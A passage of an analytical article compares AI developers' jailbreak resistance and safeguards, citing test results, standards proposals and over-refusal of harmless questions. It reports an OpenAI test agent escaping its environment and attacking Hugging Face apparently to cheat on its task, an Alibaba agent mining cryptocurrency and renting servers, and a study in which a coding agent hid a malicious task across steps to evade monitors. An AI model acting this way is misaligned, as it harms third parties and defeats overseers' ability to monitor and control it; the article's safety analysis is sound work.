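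Shared standards would help most if they applied to every developer. FAR.AI's Minimal Standard is one candidate. Demis Hassabis, who heads Google DeepMind, has proposed a US national standards body. As Clark describes it, developers would at first volunteer their models for review up to 30 days before release, and the arrangement could later become compulsory. Even small agreements are hard to reach. At a FAR.AI workshop, developers resisted a proposal to notify each other before training models whose reasoning people cannot read, because they feared leaking trade secrets.

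Governments may also put the most pressure on the companies that need it least. In June 2026 the US government barred foreigners from using Anthropic's Fable 5 over a cybersecurity jailbreak, three days after the model's release. Anthropic suspended it for everyone, and the government lifted the restriction on 30 June after Anthropic dealt with the jailbreak, according to AI Safety Newsletter's *AISN #76*. Two weeks later FAR.AI could not break Fable 5 but found hundreds of universal jailbreaks for Grok 4.5. It makes sense to worry most about the most capable models, but a policy that covers only those models widens the gap because it pushes the leaders to improve and leaves the trailing developers alone.

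### The case for divergence

Good safeguards cost money and annoy some customers. Anthropic's biology safeguards also catch harmless questions. When Gleave asked Fable 5 how brewers ferment sake, it passed the question to a less capable model. A developer could decide that such safeguards aren't worth the trouble. However, the record doesn't support the idea that only rich companies can afford them. As far as CAISI could tell, Z.ai trained better resistance into GLM-5.2 than DeepSeek did into V4, while xAI has lagged on safeguards even though it belongs to SpaceX.

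Frequent releases are not a convincing excuse either. xAI releases a model about every two months, so a year-long project would span six releases, but developers can build filters separately from any one model. Frequent releases also give them more chances to fix problems, as xAI did in biology in the ten weeks between Grok 4.3 and Grok 4.5.

Permissiveness can be a selling point, especially in cybersecurity. After one of OpenAI's test agents broke into Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models, OpenAI had to use an open-weight model to investigate because closed models refused to help with the analysis. Such refusals give defenders a good reason to prefer a more permissive model. Refusing borderline requests is also less practical in cybersecurity than in biology, since writing malicious software closely resembles the ordinary programming that many customers pay for. Still, in xAI's own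 test, Grok refused more borderline hacking requests than OpenAI's models did, so a weak defense against jailbreaks doesn't always come from a wish to be permissive.

Open weights are the strongest reason to expect a lasting gap. According to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*, the French nonprofit SaferAI found that GLM-5.2 was only a few months behind GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 in hacking and biology but refused none of the offensive hacking or sensitive biology tasks in the test. UK AISI's testers found that V4-Pro refused only occasionally, and that it stopped refusing after a few more tries.

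Leaving dangerous material out of training could change this, at least in biology, and OpenAI did so for its open-weight gpt-oss. Gleave says that other developers hesitate to alter the most expensive stage of training. Experiments are affordable, though. According to Cognitive Revolution, nearly replicating a small Nvidia model costs FAR.AI about $100,000 a run, and a 120-billion-parameter model costs about $2 million.

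### The next few releases

On plain requests, the companies that host their own models should soon score too close together for the tests to distinguish them. In May 2026, xAI was already within 8 points of OpenAI on HELM's version of HarmBench.

xAI and Google will probably catch up on resistance to jailbreaks one field at a time. Between Grok 4.3 and Grok 4.5, only one of FAR.AI's five fields, biology, improved. At one field per release, the other four would take four more releases, or about eight months at xAI's usual pace. This estimate extrapolates from one release and may be too short, because biology was probably the easiest field. It has a clearer line between dangerous and harmless questions than chemistry or hacking, and the companies had concentrated on it. If FAR.AI's test still finds dozens of universal jailbreaks for a new Grok in mid-2027, this optimistic forecast is wrong.

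Attackers will probably keep breaking the safeguards of open-weight models within hours. Better refusal training may make the next GLM or Kimi model more resistant to casual misuse, but this forecast would be wrong only if an open-weight model withstood skilled attackers for weeks, including attempts to retrain it.

### What misuse results say about other dangers

A model could also do harm no user requested, for example by pursuing its own goal or cheating on a task. Developers who prevent misuse well may handle this better, both because they may be more careful in general and because some of the same tools help. A monitor that checks a model's reasoning for signs of a harmful request can also check it for the model's own harmful plans. Gleave observes that a jailbroken model has difficulty leaving its next steps out of its reasoning.

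The filters that protect a public product are weak evidence of how closely a company watches the models it runs internally. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol was one of the two models that withstood all of FAR.AI's attacks. Yet in the summer of 2026, an OpenAI agent escaped its test environment and attacked Hugging Face's systems, apparently to cheat on its task. OpenAI had removed the model's cyber safeguards for the test, its internal monitoring did not catch the agent, and Hugging Face noticed the attack first. Gleave considers an Alibaba agent called ROME more worrying, because it mined cryptocurrency and tried to rent servers elsewhere. One incident each at a leading and a trailing company can't show which developer's agents misbehave more often.

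Results don't carry over reliably even from one kind of misuse to another, as Grok's and Gemini's results in biology and chemistry show. Conley and Chang found that results on single prompts don't reliably carry over to conversations either. F5's *CASI and ARS Leaderboards* (2026) scores models separately for ordinary jailbreaks and for attacks on agents. Both scores measure resistance to an outside attacker, so a model could resist every attack and still cheat when nobody is attacking it.

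Catching a model that hides its actions is also harder than catching a user who asks for something forbidden. The users FAR.AI imitated had to state their request, at least in disguise, while an agent with its own aim can wait until its work gives it cover. Clark summarizes an experiment by Imperial College London and UK AISI in which a coding agent hid a malicious task inside legitimate work. When the agent spread the malicious task over several steps, the weakest of the standard monitors missed 93% of the successful attacks, and a combination of four monitors still missed 47%.

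Some evidence points the other way. The GPT and Claude models did well on both loss of control and misuse in Concordia AI's risk index. But the index also depends on a model's capabilities, so it is an imperfect measure of how carefully a company handles the danger.

Failing a misuse test is probably more informative than passing one. Suppose that half of all developers are careful about loss of control. Careful ones pass a misuse test 90% of the time and careless ones 50% of the time, because even a careless company may work on misuse to avoid bad publicity. (The numbers are invented.) The chance that a developer is careful, given that it passed, is

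(0.5 × 0.9) / (0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.5) ≈ 64%

and given that it failed,

(0.5 × 0.1) / (0.5 × 0.1 + 0.5 × 0.5) ≈ 17%

A pass raises the estimate by 14 points, and a failure lowers it by 33. This result depends on the assumption that careful companies rarely fail, which may be wrong. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro failed FAR.AI's standard in July 2026, the same month the Future of Life Institute ranked Google DeepMind third of nine companies for its wider safety practices.
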